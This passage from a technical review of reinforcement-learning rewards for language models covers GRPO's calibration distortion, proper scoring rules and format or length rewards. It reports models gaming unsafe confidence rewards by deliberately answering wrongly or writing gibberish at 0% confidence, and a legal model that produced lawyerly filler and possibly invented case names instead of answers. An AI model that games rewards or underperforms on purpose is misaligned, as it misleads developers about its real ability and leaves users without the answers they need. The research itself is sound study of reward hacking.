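Removing these divisions seems to matter little for accuracy, at least in short runs. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model for 80 steps on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Standard GRPO reached 52.6% accuracy. Two runs without either division reached 52.9% and 54.4%, an average gain smaller than the difference between the two runs. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only right responses with training on only wrong ones, and found the same performance trends with and without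 the length bias. These results aren't evidence against the bias, because it affects the length of wrong answers, which can change while accuracy stays the same.

### Why the division favors extreme forecasts

The fifth argument concerns a model that forecasts the probability of an event, rather than answering a question and then rating its answer. Its reward depends on whether the event happens. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that GRPO makes such forecasts overconfident even when the reward is a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for reporting the true probability.

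Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.8, and half the responses in a group forecast 0.7 while the other half forecast 0.9. The Brier rule penalizes each response by the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome. All the responses share the same outcome.

| | Event happens (80%) | Event does not happen (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.17 |
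| Reward for 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.17 |
| Advantage of 0.9 without the division | +0.04 | −0.16 | 0 |
| Advantage of 0.9 with the division | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |

The forecasts of 0.9 and 0.7 are equally far from the true probability of 0.8, so they have the same expected reward. Without the division, they also have the same expected advantage, because four small gains for the 0.9 forecast offset one large loss. The division makes the gain and the loss the same size. The 0.9 forecast scores higher four times out of five, so its expected advantage becomes 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, while that of the 0.7 forecast becomes −0.6.

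Training also pushes an honest forecast toward overconfidence. If half the group gives 0.8 and half gives 0.9, the honest 0.8 has the better expected reward, but 0.9 is again closer to the outcome four times out of five, so its average advantage is +0.6. By the same arithmetic, 0.99 has the advantage over 0.9.

For the general case, let r(q, 1) and r(q, 0) be the rewards for a forecast q when the event does and does not happen. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the group's mean rewards in the two cases, and σ₁ and σ₀ the standard deviations. In a large group, Bereket and Leskovec find that the expected advantage of q is approximately

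p × (r(q, 1) − μ₁) / σ₁ + (1 − p) × (r(q, 0) − μ₀) / σ₀,

where p is the true probability. Without σ₁ and σ₀, this would be the correct expected advantage. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, express the same distortion as a false target. For large groups, the division moves the model as an undivided reward would if the event's probability were

(p / σ₁) / (p / σ₁ + (1 − p) / σ₀).

In the first example, σ₁ is 0.04 and σ₀ is 0.16, so training treats an event with an 80% chance as if its chance were 94%.

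The target moves as the forecasts move. When forecasts cluster tightly around a value m, any smooth proper scoring rule makes σ₁ and σ₀ stand in the ratio (1 − m) to m. The formula then reduces to

odds of the target = odds of the event × odds of the current forecast,

where odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not. An 80% event has odds of 4. Forecasts near 80% give a target with odds of 16, or 94%. Once the forecasts reach 94%, the target has odds of 64, or 98.5%. For any event more likely than not, the target stays above the forecast until the forecast reaches the top of the scale, and for less likely events it stays below until the forecast reaches the bottom. Bereket and Leskovec examined the Brier rule and the logarithmic rule, which pays the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and suspected that other proper rules would behave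 the same way. For tightly clustered forecasts, the odds formula shows that they do.

### Tests of the forecasting argument

Bereket and Leskovec's simulation closely matches this prediction. They created 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories and gave each category a true rate of "yes" answers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A minimal model chose one of 99 forecasts, from 0.01 to 0.99, and was rewarded with the logarithmic score. With GRPO, it learned to forecast 0.99 for every category with a rate above one half and 0.01 for the rest. Its ECE was 0.239, close to the 0.24 expected from such a policy when rates are evenly spread. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the ECE was 0.002. PPO and RLOO, which also omit this division, had ECEs of 0.005 and 0.002. Accuracy was 75% in every case, counting a forecast above one half as a "yes".

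They then trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, on results from a large laboratory experiment. For each question, the model predicted whether reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes. The results were similar on genes absent from the training data.

| Training algorithm | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
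| GRPO without the division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

None of these runs divided by response length, so the length bias cannot explain the difference. GRPO's reward on validation questions began to fall early, but Bereket and Leskovec tested it after as many steps as the other models to see where it would end up. A developer who stopped at the highest validation reward would probably have obtained a less overconfident model.

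Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had already found the problem in forecasts of real events, in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They used the Brier rule to train a 14-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. After standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model wrote that the probability was "extremely low, almost zero" and then answered 0.000. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, only 7.9% of forecasts fell in those ranges.

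This comparison is suggestive, but some events are nearly certain, so a count of extreme forecasts does not measure calibration. Removing the division also led some responses to switch between English and Chinese or break into gibberish, and Turtel and colleagues warn that undivided rewards make training more sensitive to outliers.

In a more recent and more direct test, Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, to search for news and forecast events that could have more than two outcomes. They trained it with and without the division, once using the Brier rule and once using the logarithmic rule. Under both training rules, the division worsened the forecasts' Brier and logarithmic scores and left accuracy about the same. It mostly harmed calibration rather than the model's ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, and it made the forecasts too extreme.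 When there are several outcomes, their formula also allows the division to flatten the forecasts or move probability from one outcome to another, depending on the spreads.

### When a model rates its own answers

In most work on language models' confidence, a model answers a question and states how likely its answer is to be right. This weakens the argument, because a group can then contain both right and wrong answers.

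Suppose again that half the responses state 0.7 and half state 0.9, but each gives its own answer, with an independent 80% chance of being right. In a very large group, the mean and the standard deviation hardly depend on any one response's outcome. Dividing by the standard deviation then scales all the advantages by the same factor, so the two confidences still have the same expected advantage.

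The tie does not hold in a small group, because the spread depends heavily on how many answers happen to be right. Enumerating every combination of right and wrong answers for the Brier penalty alone gives a stated confidence of 0.9 an expected advantage of +0.42 in groups of four and +0.21 in groups of eight. With a shared outcome, the expected advantage is +0.6 at any group size.

The full distortion returns if every response gives the same answer, since all of them are then right or wrong together. This happens when a model has settled on one answer to a question it cannot learn. The division could then distort the model's stated confidence, even if that confidence was honest at first and the reward is a proper scoring rule.

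In the best-known experiments on stated confidence, Damani and colleagues trained models with RLCR, which adds a Brier penalty on stated confidence to the correctness reward, and obtained much better calibration. But they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, citing Turtel and colleagues, and sampled 32 responses per question, so their results don't show that the same reward would work with standard GRPO. They describe removing the division as part of their general training set-up. If they also removed it for the model they trained only for correctness, that model's overconfidence did not depend on the division.

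Ma and colleagues kept the division in their own method, used groups of eight, and still reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 0.435 to 0.128. However, they rewarded confidence for being close to a blend of whether the response was right and the share of the whole group that was right, rather than using the Brier rule. Including the group's share gives every response a target between 0 and 1, and a confidence nearer that target receives a higher reward whatever the spread. The division can therefore coexist with better calibration under a different reward.

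Ma and colleagues also trained a model with RLCR, and its stated confidence collapsed toward extreme values. The division could produce that pattern, but they attribute it to the noise in learning from single right-or-wrong outcomes. Two RLCR runs that differed only in the division would help separate these explanations.

### What proofs about idealized training cannot show

The proofs treat training as if it could make one response more likely without affecting anything else, but a real model uses the same weights for every question and every part of a response. Damani and colleagues' correctness-trained model didn't have to state its confidence during training. Afterward, the researchers added an unfinished sentence about confidence to its response and had the model complete it with a number. Training never acted on that number directly, so the proofs don't predict how it should change,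 and any effect must have come through the shared weights. The researchers also gave the original model a different prompt, so the wording may explain part of the difference between the two models' confidence.

Most of the proofs establish the direction or endpoint of training, but not its speed. Under the odds formula, a forecast of 80% moves to the top of the scale, but the formula doesn't show whether that takes a hundred updates or a million. Ma and colleagues trained for about 120 steps, which may be far too few to reach the optimum their proposition describes. Ye and colleagues limit their result to a single update with the evidence held fixed, and say it doesn't establish how well calibrated the fully trained model is.

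## Mathematical conditions for a reward that makes stated confidence honest

A reward can make stated confidence honest only if it depends on that confidence, and a plain correctness reward does not. Among rewards that do, some are highest on average when the model states its confidence honestly, while others encourage it to exaggerate or even to answer wrongly on purpose.

### Proper scoring rules

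Suppose a model gives an answer that has probability p of being right, and states confidence q. A scoring rule turns q and the outcome into a penalty. The rule is proper if q = p minimizes the expected penalty, and strictly proper if q = p is the only value that does.

The Brier penalty is (1 − q)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one, so its expected value is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

The derivative with respect to q is −2p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q, which simplifies to 2(q − p). It is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the expected penalty is lowest at q = p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.21 if the model states 70%, 0.25 if it states 90% and 0.30 if it states 100%.

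The logarithmic rule is also strictly proper. Its penalty is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The derivative of the expected penalty is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p.

The absolute difference between stated confidence q and the outcome is not a proper penalty. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected penalty is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, or p + (1 − 2p)q. When p is above one half, this falls as q rises, so a model with a 70% chance of being right does best by claiming 100%. Tan and colleagues point out that the reward Ma and colleagues used, which is also based on a distance, is not proper either. It still improved calibration, so a reward can evidently help without being proper, but it doesn't guarantee that a model does best by stating its true chance of being right.

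### Why a reward for calibration alone fails

If a model states the true probability p that its answer is correct, its expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p). This penalty is highest at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 and p = 1. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, therefore scores as well as one that is certain to be right, given with 100% confidence. A model that doesn't know the answer can always avoid the penalty by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence.

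Models learn to do this. Damani and colleagues took the model they had trained for correctness on HotpotQA and continued its training with the Brier penalty as the only reward. It wrote empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration error was also zero. Tan and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2.5-3B on four datasets with either the Brier or the logarithmic penalty alone, and accuracy was close to zero in every case.

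### The RLCR reward

With RLCR's payment of 1 for correctness, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², or 2q − q², and a wrong one earns −q². The expected reward is

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last form separates the two incentives. The term (q − p)² is the penalty for misstating the confidence, and it is zero when q = p. The expected reward is then p², so an answer that is more likely to be correct always has a higher expected reward. An answer with an honest confidence of 50% earns 0.25 on average and one with an honest confidence of 60% earns 0.36, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0.

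The theorem of Damani and colleagues applies to any question, assuming each possible answer y has a fixed probability p(y) of being right. Whatever answer the model gives, its expected reward is highest when its stated confidence equals p(y). Among answers given with this honest confidence, the one most likely to be right has the highest expected reward.

Once the model has written an answer to a mathematics problem, that answer is either right or wrong, so its objective probability of being correct is 1 or 0. Damani and colleagues note that a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain. In the theorem, p therefore has to be the probability that the answer is correct given what the model can tell about it.

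The Brier penalty must also not be too large relative to the reward for correctness. If the penalty is multiplied by k, an honest answer receives an average reward of p − kp(1 − p). With k = 2, that is negative for every answer with less than a 50% chance of being right, so a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence scores higher. The same problem appears for any k above 1, so RLCR, which uses k = 1, has the largest safe penalty for a correctness reward of 1.

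### Why the logarithmic rule fails at equal weight

Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic one gives a reward of 1 + ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The confidence part is still strictly proper, so a model still does best to be honest about whatever answer it gives. But an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns

0.5 × (1 + ln 0.5) + 0.5 × ln 0.5 = 0.5 − 0.693 ≈ −0.19,

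while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns ln 1 = 0. Honest answers pay more than deliberate errors only when their chance of being right exceeds about 64.8%.

Damani and colleagues derive a general test. Write S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) for the penalties on a right and a wrong answer given with confidence p, and λ for the correctness payment. The reward for an honest answer never falls as p rises if and only if

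S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p.

For the Brier rule, the left side is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1. For the logarithmic rule, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite reward is large enough.

They confirmed the failure in a toy task. A model saw up to five draws from a lottery with five outcomes of unknown probability, then had to predict the next draw. With the logarithmic penalty, it learned to write −1, an invalid outcome, with confidence 0 almost every time. With the Brier penalty, it made real predictions and got 34.4% right. The instructions had told the model it could write −1 with confidence 0 if it was very unsure, so the task shows which response earns more reward, but not whether a model would discover that response unaided. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version of RLCR showed no sign of deliberate errors and reached 59.5% accuracy, against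 62.1% for the Brier version.

### General conditions for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues ask which rewards are safe from the exploitation they call confidence reward hacking. The reward for stated confidence q is f(q) if the answer is right and g(q) if it is wrong, where both functions are smooth. A safe reward makes honest confidence the best choice for every probability p that the answer is right, and it never gives a lower expected reward to an answer that is more likely to be right.

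The first requirement means that the derivative of the expected reward, p f′(q) + (1 − p) g′(q), must be zero at q = p. This ties the two functions together, and the theorem adds a sign condition:

f′(q) / (1 − q) = −g′(q) / q ≥ 0 for every q between 0 and 1.

As stated confidence rises, then, right answers must never pay less and wrong answers must never pay more. The second requirement becomes

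f(0) ≥ g(0),

where the values at 0 are limits. A right answer given with almost no confidence must pay at least as much as a wrong one.

Comparing f and g at a confidence of 0 is enough. The expected reward for an honest answer, p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p), has slope f(p) − g(p) because the other terms cancel by the first condition. This slope is smallest at p = 0, since f never decreases and g never increases. RLCR passes with equality, since f(0) = g(0) = 0. The logarithmic reward fails because f(q) tends to minus infinity as q approaches 0.

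If the expected reward for honest reporting falls as accuracy rises over some range, a model can gain by lowering its own accuracy. Suppose honestly stating 40% confidence yields a lower expected reward than honestly stating 20%. A model with a 40% chance of being right can give its best answer half the time and gibberish the other half, and state 20% every time. Its stated confidence is then perfectly calibrated, and its expected reward is higher than if it had always given its best answer and stated 40%.

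Tan and colleagues' theorem covers the same reward functions as RLCR's, because any pair f and g can be rewritten as a fixed reward for correctness minus a scoring rule. They present it as a generalization because it lets the reward for correctness vary with confidence. It mainly adds a simpler check and a way to construct safe rewards.

One of those rewards, the "Brier-log hybrid", also helps explain more precisely why the logarithmic rule fails. It gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Its penalty for confident errors is unlimited, yet it avoids the logarithmic rule's failure. Only an unlimited penalty on right answers given with low confidence causes that failure.

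### From overconfidence to underconfidence

Safe rewards differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. RLCR penalizes both equally, by (q − p)². Tan and colleagues constructed two families of safe rewards around RLCR, each with an adjustable parameter k. One penalizes overconfidence less and approaches the plain correctness reward as k grows, while the other penalizes it more and approaches the Brier-log hybrid.

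The table gives the loss in expected reward for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, calculated from their formulas. The last column shows how far average stated confidence exceeded accuracy after they trained Qwen2.5-3B on BigMath, a set of math problems.

| Reward | Loss from stating 90% | Loss from stating 50% | Confidence minus accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | +31.7 points |
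| Overconfidence family, k = 4 | 0.018 | 0.024 | +3.8 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 | +2.4 |
| Underconfidence family, k = 4 | 0.081 | 0.049 | −4.2 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 | +0.5 |

The measured order mostly matches the theory, but the hybrid should have produced the least confident model and did not. Apart from the first row, the differences are only a few points, and each row describes a single training run. An asymmetric penalty should also affect a model only if it is unsure of its probability of being correct, since honest confidence remains optimal under all these rewards. A developer might choose such a reward when overconfidence does more harm than underconfidence, or the reverse.

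### When models exploit an unsafe reward

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with unsafe rewards on the same four datasets. All the runs omitted GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so that distortion cannot explain the results. DeepMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems. The researchers modified HotpotQA by removing two paragraphs from each question's sources. Easy questions kept both paragraphs needed for the answer, while hard ones kept neither. The table shows accuracy in percent.

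| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 67.4 | 53.1 | 65.7 | 62.7 | 21.0 |
| RLCR (safe) | 66.8 | 51.1 | 65.0 | 63.2 | 20.3 |
| Double Brier penalty (unsafe) | 67.1 | 0.0 | 65.1 | 53.0 | 9.6 |
| Logarithmic, equal weight (unsafe) | 63.4 | 0.0 | 64.7 | 20.2 | 2.0 |

On the modified HotpotQA, the double Brier penalty cut accuracy by more than half on hard questions but by only about a sixth on easy ones, so the model seems to have given up more often on the hard ones. The logarithmic reward lowered accuracy further, as expected from its higher break-even point. On DeepMath both rewards destroyed accuracy completely, and on the ordinary HotpotQA neither reduced it much.

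The starting accuracy may explain part of this difference. With the double Brier penalty, the reward for an honest answer falls as p rises from 0 to 25%, then rises. For the logarithmic reward, the turning point is about 27%. Before this training, the model got 25% of the BigMath questions right and 16% of the DeepMath questions, so on DeepMath, small gains in accuracy would have lowered its reward once its confidence became honest.

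But incentives alone do not predict the outcome. On the hardest third of BigMath, the correctness-trained model got 32.3% right, well below the 50% break-even point, and the double Brier penalty barely changed that figure (31.9%). The logarithmic reward also did far less harm in Damani and colleagues' experiment, which trained on a similar modified HotpotQA but used a larger model and 32 responses per question instead of eight. They suspect that both the data and model size matter.

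A smaller weight can make the logarithmic penalty safe in practice. Tan and colleagues multiplied the penalty by about 0.19 and treated a stated confidence of 0 as 1/202. With those settings, the unsafe range lies below the lowest confidence the model can state, and accuracy stayed close to the level reached by training on correctness alone.

### The threshold rule for abstention

Late in training with an unsafe reward, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0. Many users would prefer that to a guess. The problem is that the logarithmic reward makes giving up worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is below 65%, a threshold nobody chose. A developer who wants a model to abstain can set the threshold deliberately.

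Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a rule for doing so. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the chosen threshold. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive exactly when p exceeds t, so answering is worthwhile only above the threshold. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3, and 90% requires 9. The 2025 paper gives 2 points for 75%, but that is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds. Setting t to 0 gives the binary reward.

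Kalai and colleagues proposed the rule for tests rather than for training. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong, and they argue that developers who compete on such scores will keep producing models that guess. Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted points for wrong answers to discourage guessing. They acknowledge that the rule treats all errors as equally serious and ignores partial ways of expressing doubt, such as leaving out a dubious detail.

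*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) adapts the rule to training by multiplying all the scores by 1 − t, so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. The best decision stays the same, but a high threshold no longer produces very large penalties. This matters mainly for training algorithms that do not rescale rewards themselves, unlike GRPO, which does so by division.

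A fixed penalty of λ points corresponds to a threshold of λ/(1 + λ). *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each value of λ gives only one balance between answering and abstaining, so a developer who wants a different balance has to train again. Kalai and colleagues would avoid this by stating the threshold t in the instructions for each question. A single model can then get the best expected score at every threshold if it answers exactly when its chance of being right exceeds t. They call this behavioral calibration, and an examiner can check it by varying t, without asking the model to state its confidence.

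The threshold rule and RLCR turn out to be closely related. Imagine scoring a stated confidence q at every threshold from 0 to 1, counting the model as answering wherever t is below q and as abstaining elsewhere. If w(t) is the weight on each threshold, the totals are

f(q) = ∫₀^q w(t) dt for a right answer, and

g(q) = −∫₀^q w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt for a wrong one.

With w(t) = 2(1 − t), these equal 2q − q² and −q², which is the RLCR reward. Equal weight on every threshold gives the Brier-log hybrid. The hybrid is harsher on overconfidence because it gives more weight than RLCR to high thresholds, where errors are penalized most. Tan and colleagues prove that every safe reward has this form, apart from constants added to f and g, where the constant added to f must be at least as large as the one added to g. They build on a version of Kalai and colleagues' proposal published in *Nature* in 2026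 and on two follow-up studies that had already averaged over thresholds. They also credit a 1966 paper on examinations with an almost identical formula.

### What the theorems leave out

The theorems identify the best policy, but training may not reach it, partly because the incentive to improve can be weak. If the model states its confidence honestly, raising an answer's chance of being right from 5% to 10% raises the expected reward by only 0.0075 under RLCR, compared with 0.05 under the binary reward. The Brier-log hybrid rewards such gains even less. Although it is provably safe, the hybrid scored only 33.1% on easy questions in Tan and colleagues' experiment on DeepMath, 20 points below correctness-only training. The weak incentive is one possible reason for the low score.

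Honest confidence reflects only the information the model has about its chance of success. After RLCR training on BigMath, the 3B model's expected calibration error was only 2.4 points, but its average confidence was 9 points below its accuracy on the easiest third of the questions and 19 points above it on the hardest third. A calibrated model that only partly recognizes which questions are hard would show this pattern. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* gives the same caveat about the threshold rule, which gives a model a reason to act on its chance of success but does not ensure that it can estimate that chance accurately.

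In practice, p is the probability that the verifier accepts the answer. If a model is certain of its answer but the extractor misses one answer in five, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating 80% confidence. Training can therefore build the verifier's errors into the model's stated confidence, a limitation Tan and colleagues acknowledge.

Finally, the theorems cover only the questions the model is rewarded on. A model could be honest on all of them and state 100% confidence on every other question without losing any reward. Whether honesty carries over to other questions depends on how the model generalizes. Damani and colleagues found that calibration error after RLCR training was much higher on unfamiliar datasets than on HotpotQA.

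## Experiments in which the reward pays for format, length or style

A reward for a surface feature does not depend on whether the answer is correct, but it can still raise or lower accuracy. If training could adjust the probability of each response separately, accuracy would rise when responses with the rewarded feature were right more often than other responses to the same question, and fall when they were right less often. Experimenters have produced both outcomes, and some have found accuracy gains even from rewards assigned at random.

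### A legal model that stopped giving answers

In their legal experiment, Sahoo and Shenk rewarded Qwen3-8B for sounding like a lawyer, whether or not its answers were right:

R = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length.

Each quantity is the number of standard deviations by which a response exceeds the untrained model's average, limited to between −3 and 3. The questions came from 16 yes-or-no tasks in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, and covered subjects such as hearsay, jurisdiction and consumer contracts. The model was instructed to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The table gives the results on 320 test questions.

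| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Readable answers | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

Accuracy fell on all 16 tasks and reached zero on nine. For one question about a contract clause, the original model wrote only "Answer: Yes", which was correct. The trained model wrote 203 words about the clause, without citations or legal terms, and gave no answer.

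Length had the smallest weight in the reward, and by the published formula the extra 86 words directly added only about 0.4 to it. Responses may still have grown so much because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Few responses contained a citation or legal term before training. When none of the eight responses in a group contains one, their rewards differ only because of length, and the division cancels length's small weight. Longer responses also have more room for citations and legal terms.

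The missing answers may reflect the 256-token limit rather than a learned tendency not to answer. Average length rose from 136 tokens at step 5 to 250 over the second half of the 476 steps. In the last batch it was exactly 256, so every response hit the limit. The reward favored longer responses up to about 308 words, more than the limit allowed. Truncation alone could account for most of the loss. Sahoo and Shenk trained one model with one set of weights and one random seed, so the size of the collapse could differ in another run.

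### The proof that abstaining is optimal

Sahoo and Shenk also offer a proof that never answering is the best policy under this kind of reward. They assume that a response can have the same citations, legal terms and length whether or not it contains an answer. Omitting the answer then does not lower the reward, so a model that never answers scores at least as high as any other model with the same average surface features. It scores higher than a model that sometimes writes only "Answer: Yes", because that short response scores about −1.1.

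This proves less than it seems to. Under the same assumption, a long response that ends with an answer earns exactly as much reward as one that doesn't, so answering is also optimal. The bare answer earns less because it is short. The reward doesn't encourage answering, but it doesn't discourage it either until responses fill the token limit. After that, the model can include an answer only by dropping other text that might have earned more.

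Sahoo and Shenk point out that a reward term for correctness would break the tie. For this model, though, the incentive to answer would be weak. If a right answer earns w, a wrong one −w and no answer 0, a model that is right 55.6% of the time gains only 0.11w on average by answering.

### A warning score that failed along with the model

The length-based warning score, which Sahoo and Shenk call the "Confidence Theater Score", rose during training from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. By then, nearly every response scored almost the same, so the score could not separate right answers from wrong or missing ones.

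Sahoo and Shenk's check for fake citations tested only whether a citation had a plausible form. A case name passed if each party's name had at least three letters. The program found 12 case names in the trained model's responses to 84 questions, and all 12 passed, including "Boxx v. Long", which appeared five times. The researchers did not look the names up in a case database, so the number of invented cases is unknown.

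The problem was visible much earlier in plain accuracy. On the same 84 questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% at step 15 to 44.0% at step 30 and 33.3% at step 45, when training was less than a tenth complete.

### Format rewards that improve mathematics

In mathematics, rewarding only format has often raised accuracy. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, gave a reward of 1 when a program could read the final answer as a valid mathematical expression, whatever its value. For the first 15 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved as fast with this reward as with a correctness reward, and about 85% of the total improvement came in those steps. After that, the format-only model made almost no further progress, even after 100 steps.

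The stall mattered more for some models than for others. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on three tests: the AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 math competitions, and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The last column is the gain from the format reward divided by the gain from the correctness reward.

| Starting model | Before | Format reward | Correctness reward | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
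| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 101% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with extra mathematical training | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 59% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 | 44% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more right answer on it raises the average by 1.1 points. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the difference between the two rewards is hardly larger than that, but for the Llama model it is 8.3 points.

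In a separate test on MATH-500, Xin and colleagues reported the share of correctly formatted responses. With the format reward, this share rose from 87.3% to 96.3% and accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.1%. With the correctness reward, they rose to 95.0% and 74.0%. If all badly formatted responses counted as wrong, better formatting would account for 6.4 of the 8.4 points of accuracy gained with the format reward, but only 5.4 of the 12.3 points gained with the correctness reward. Most of the correctness reward's gain would then come from higher accuracy among correctly formatted responses.

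In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for correct answers worked almost as well with one training problem as with 1,209. They also tested a format reward, given for any answer the verifier could parse, which produced most of the improvement that the correctness reward did. With all 1,209 problems, the format reward raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 65.0%, compared with 73.6% for the correctness reward. With one problem, accuracy reached 65.4% with the format reward and 72.8% with the correctness reward. The format reward achieved a smaller share of the improvement when results were averaged over six benchmarks, raising accuracy from 17.6% to 28.7%, compared with 35.9% for the correctness reward.

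This gain did not come from putting already correct answers in a box. Wang and colleagues had another model, QwQ-32B, judge whether each response contained the right answer anywhere. By that standard the untrained model scored 35.8%, almost the same as its 36.0% with the usual scoring program, which suggests that formatting had hidden few correct answers. In Lyu's experiment on ARC-Challenge, by contrast, a more flexible extractor removed most of the apparent gain.

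Repetition is a better explanation. On MATH-500, about 40% of the untrained 1.5B model's responses ended in repeated text, which can keep the model from reaching a final answer. The share was about 20% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A response that never finishes gets neither a format reward nor a correctness reward, so rewarding format favors responses that are more likely to be right.

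Xin and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already solve 94.0% of the MATH-500 problems at least once in 64 attempts before any of this training. After training with the format or correctness reward, the figure was 94.0% or 94.4%. Both rewards made the model more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt, but neither noticeably widened the range of problems it could solve.

### A format reward that destroyed accuracy

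A small public experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct had the opposite result. The experimenter trained the model on 100 grade-school problems from GSM8K and rewarded it only for putting an answer between tags. The share of responses with the tags rose from 43.8% to 100%, while accuracy fell from 22.8% to 2.5%. By step 20, 96.8% of responses had the tags and accuracy had fallen to 6.0%. Once every response had the tags, all the advantages were zero, so nothing pushed accuracy back up.

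The starting model could explain part of the difference. The Qwen2.5-Math models were strong at mathematics but often failed to finish their responses, which a format reward could correct. A much smaller model that already follows instructions is probably helped less by tidier responses and hurt more by skipping its working. The reward was the same for an immediate guess as for a worked solution. The experimenter did not report whether the model had started guessing, and each run used one seed and a small test set, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

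The prompt can also affect the results. The small experiment's prompt showed the tags around the number 42, so the model could have earned the full reward by copying the example. Prompts can also make the untrained model look weaker than it is, so training with almost any reward can easily improve its score. Wang and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 51.0% to 75.4% by adding one solved problem to the prompt, without any training.

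If a test accepts answers only in the format that training rewards, learning the format can look like a gain in accuracy. In another run of the small experiment, the reward counted a correct answer only if it was inside the tags. By that measure, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 27.0%. Taking the last number in each response as the answer instead gave 26.5% before training and 28.2% after, so nearly all of the apparent improvement came from using the tags.

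### When format or length competes with correctness

Developers normally combine format or length rewards with a correctness reward, which can prevent the damage. In the small experiment, a reward weighted 0.7 for correctness and 0.3 for format raised accuracy from 25.8% to 32.5% and tag use from 39.0% to 83.8%.

However, a correctness term is not always enough. Xin and colleagues tested a published reward that combines a reward for a correct answer with a bonus proportional to response length. Responses grew so quickly that 52.9% hit the length limit by step 54, and accuracy dropped sharply. Their own length reward peaks at half the maximum length and then declines. Combined with the format reward, it brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average to 56.8% with few truncated responses. Like the legal experiment, this suggests that a length reward is most dangerous when it keeps rewarding text beyond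 the limit.

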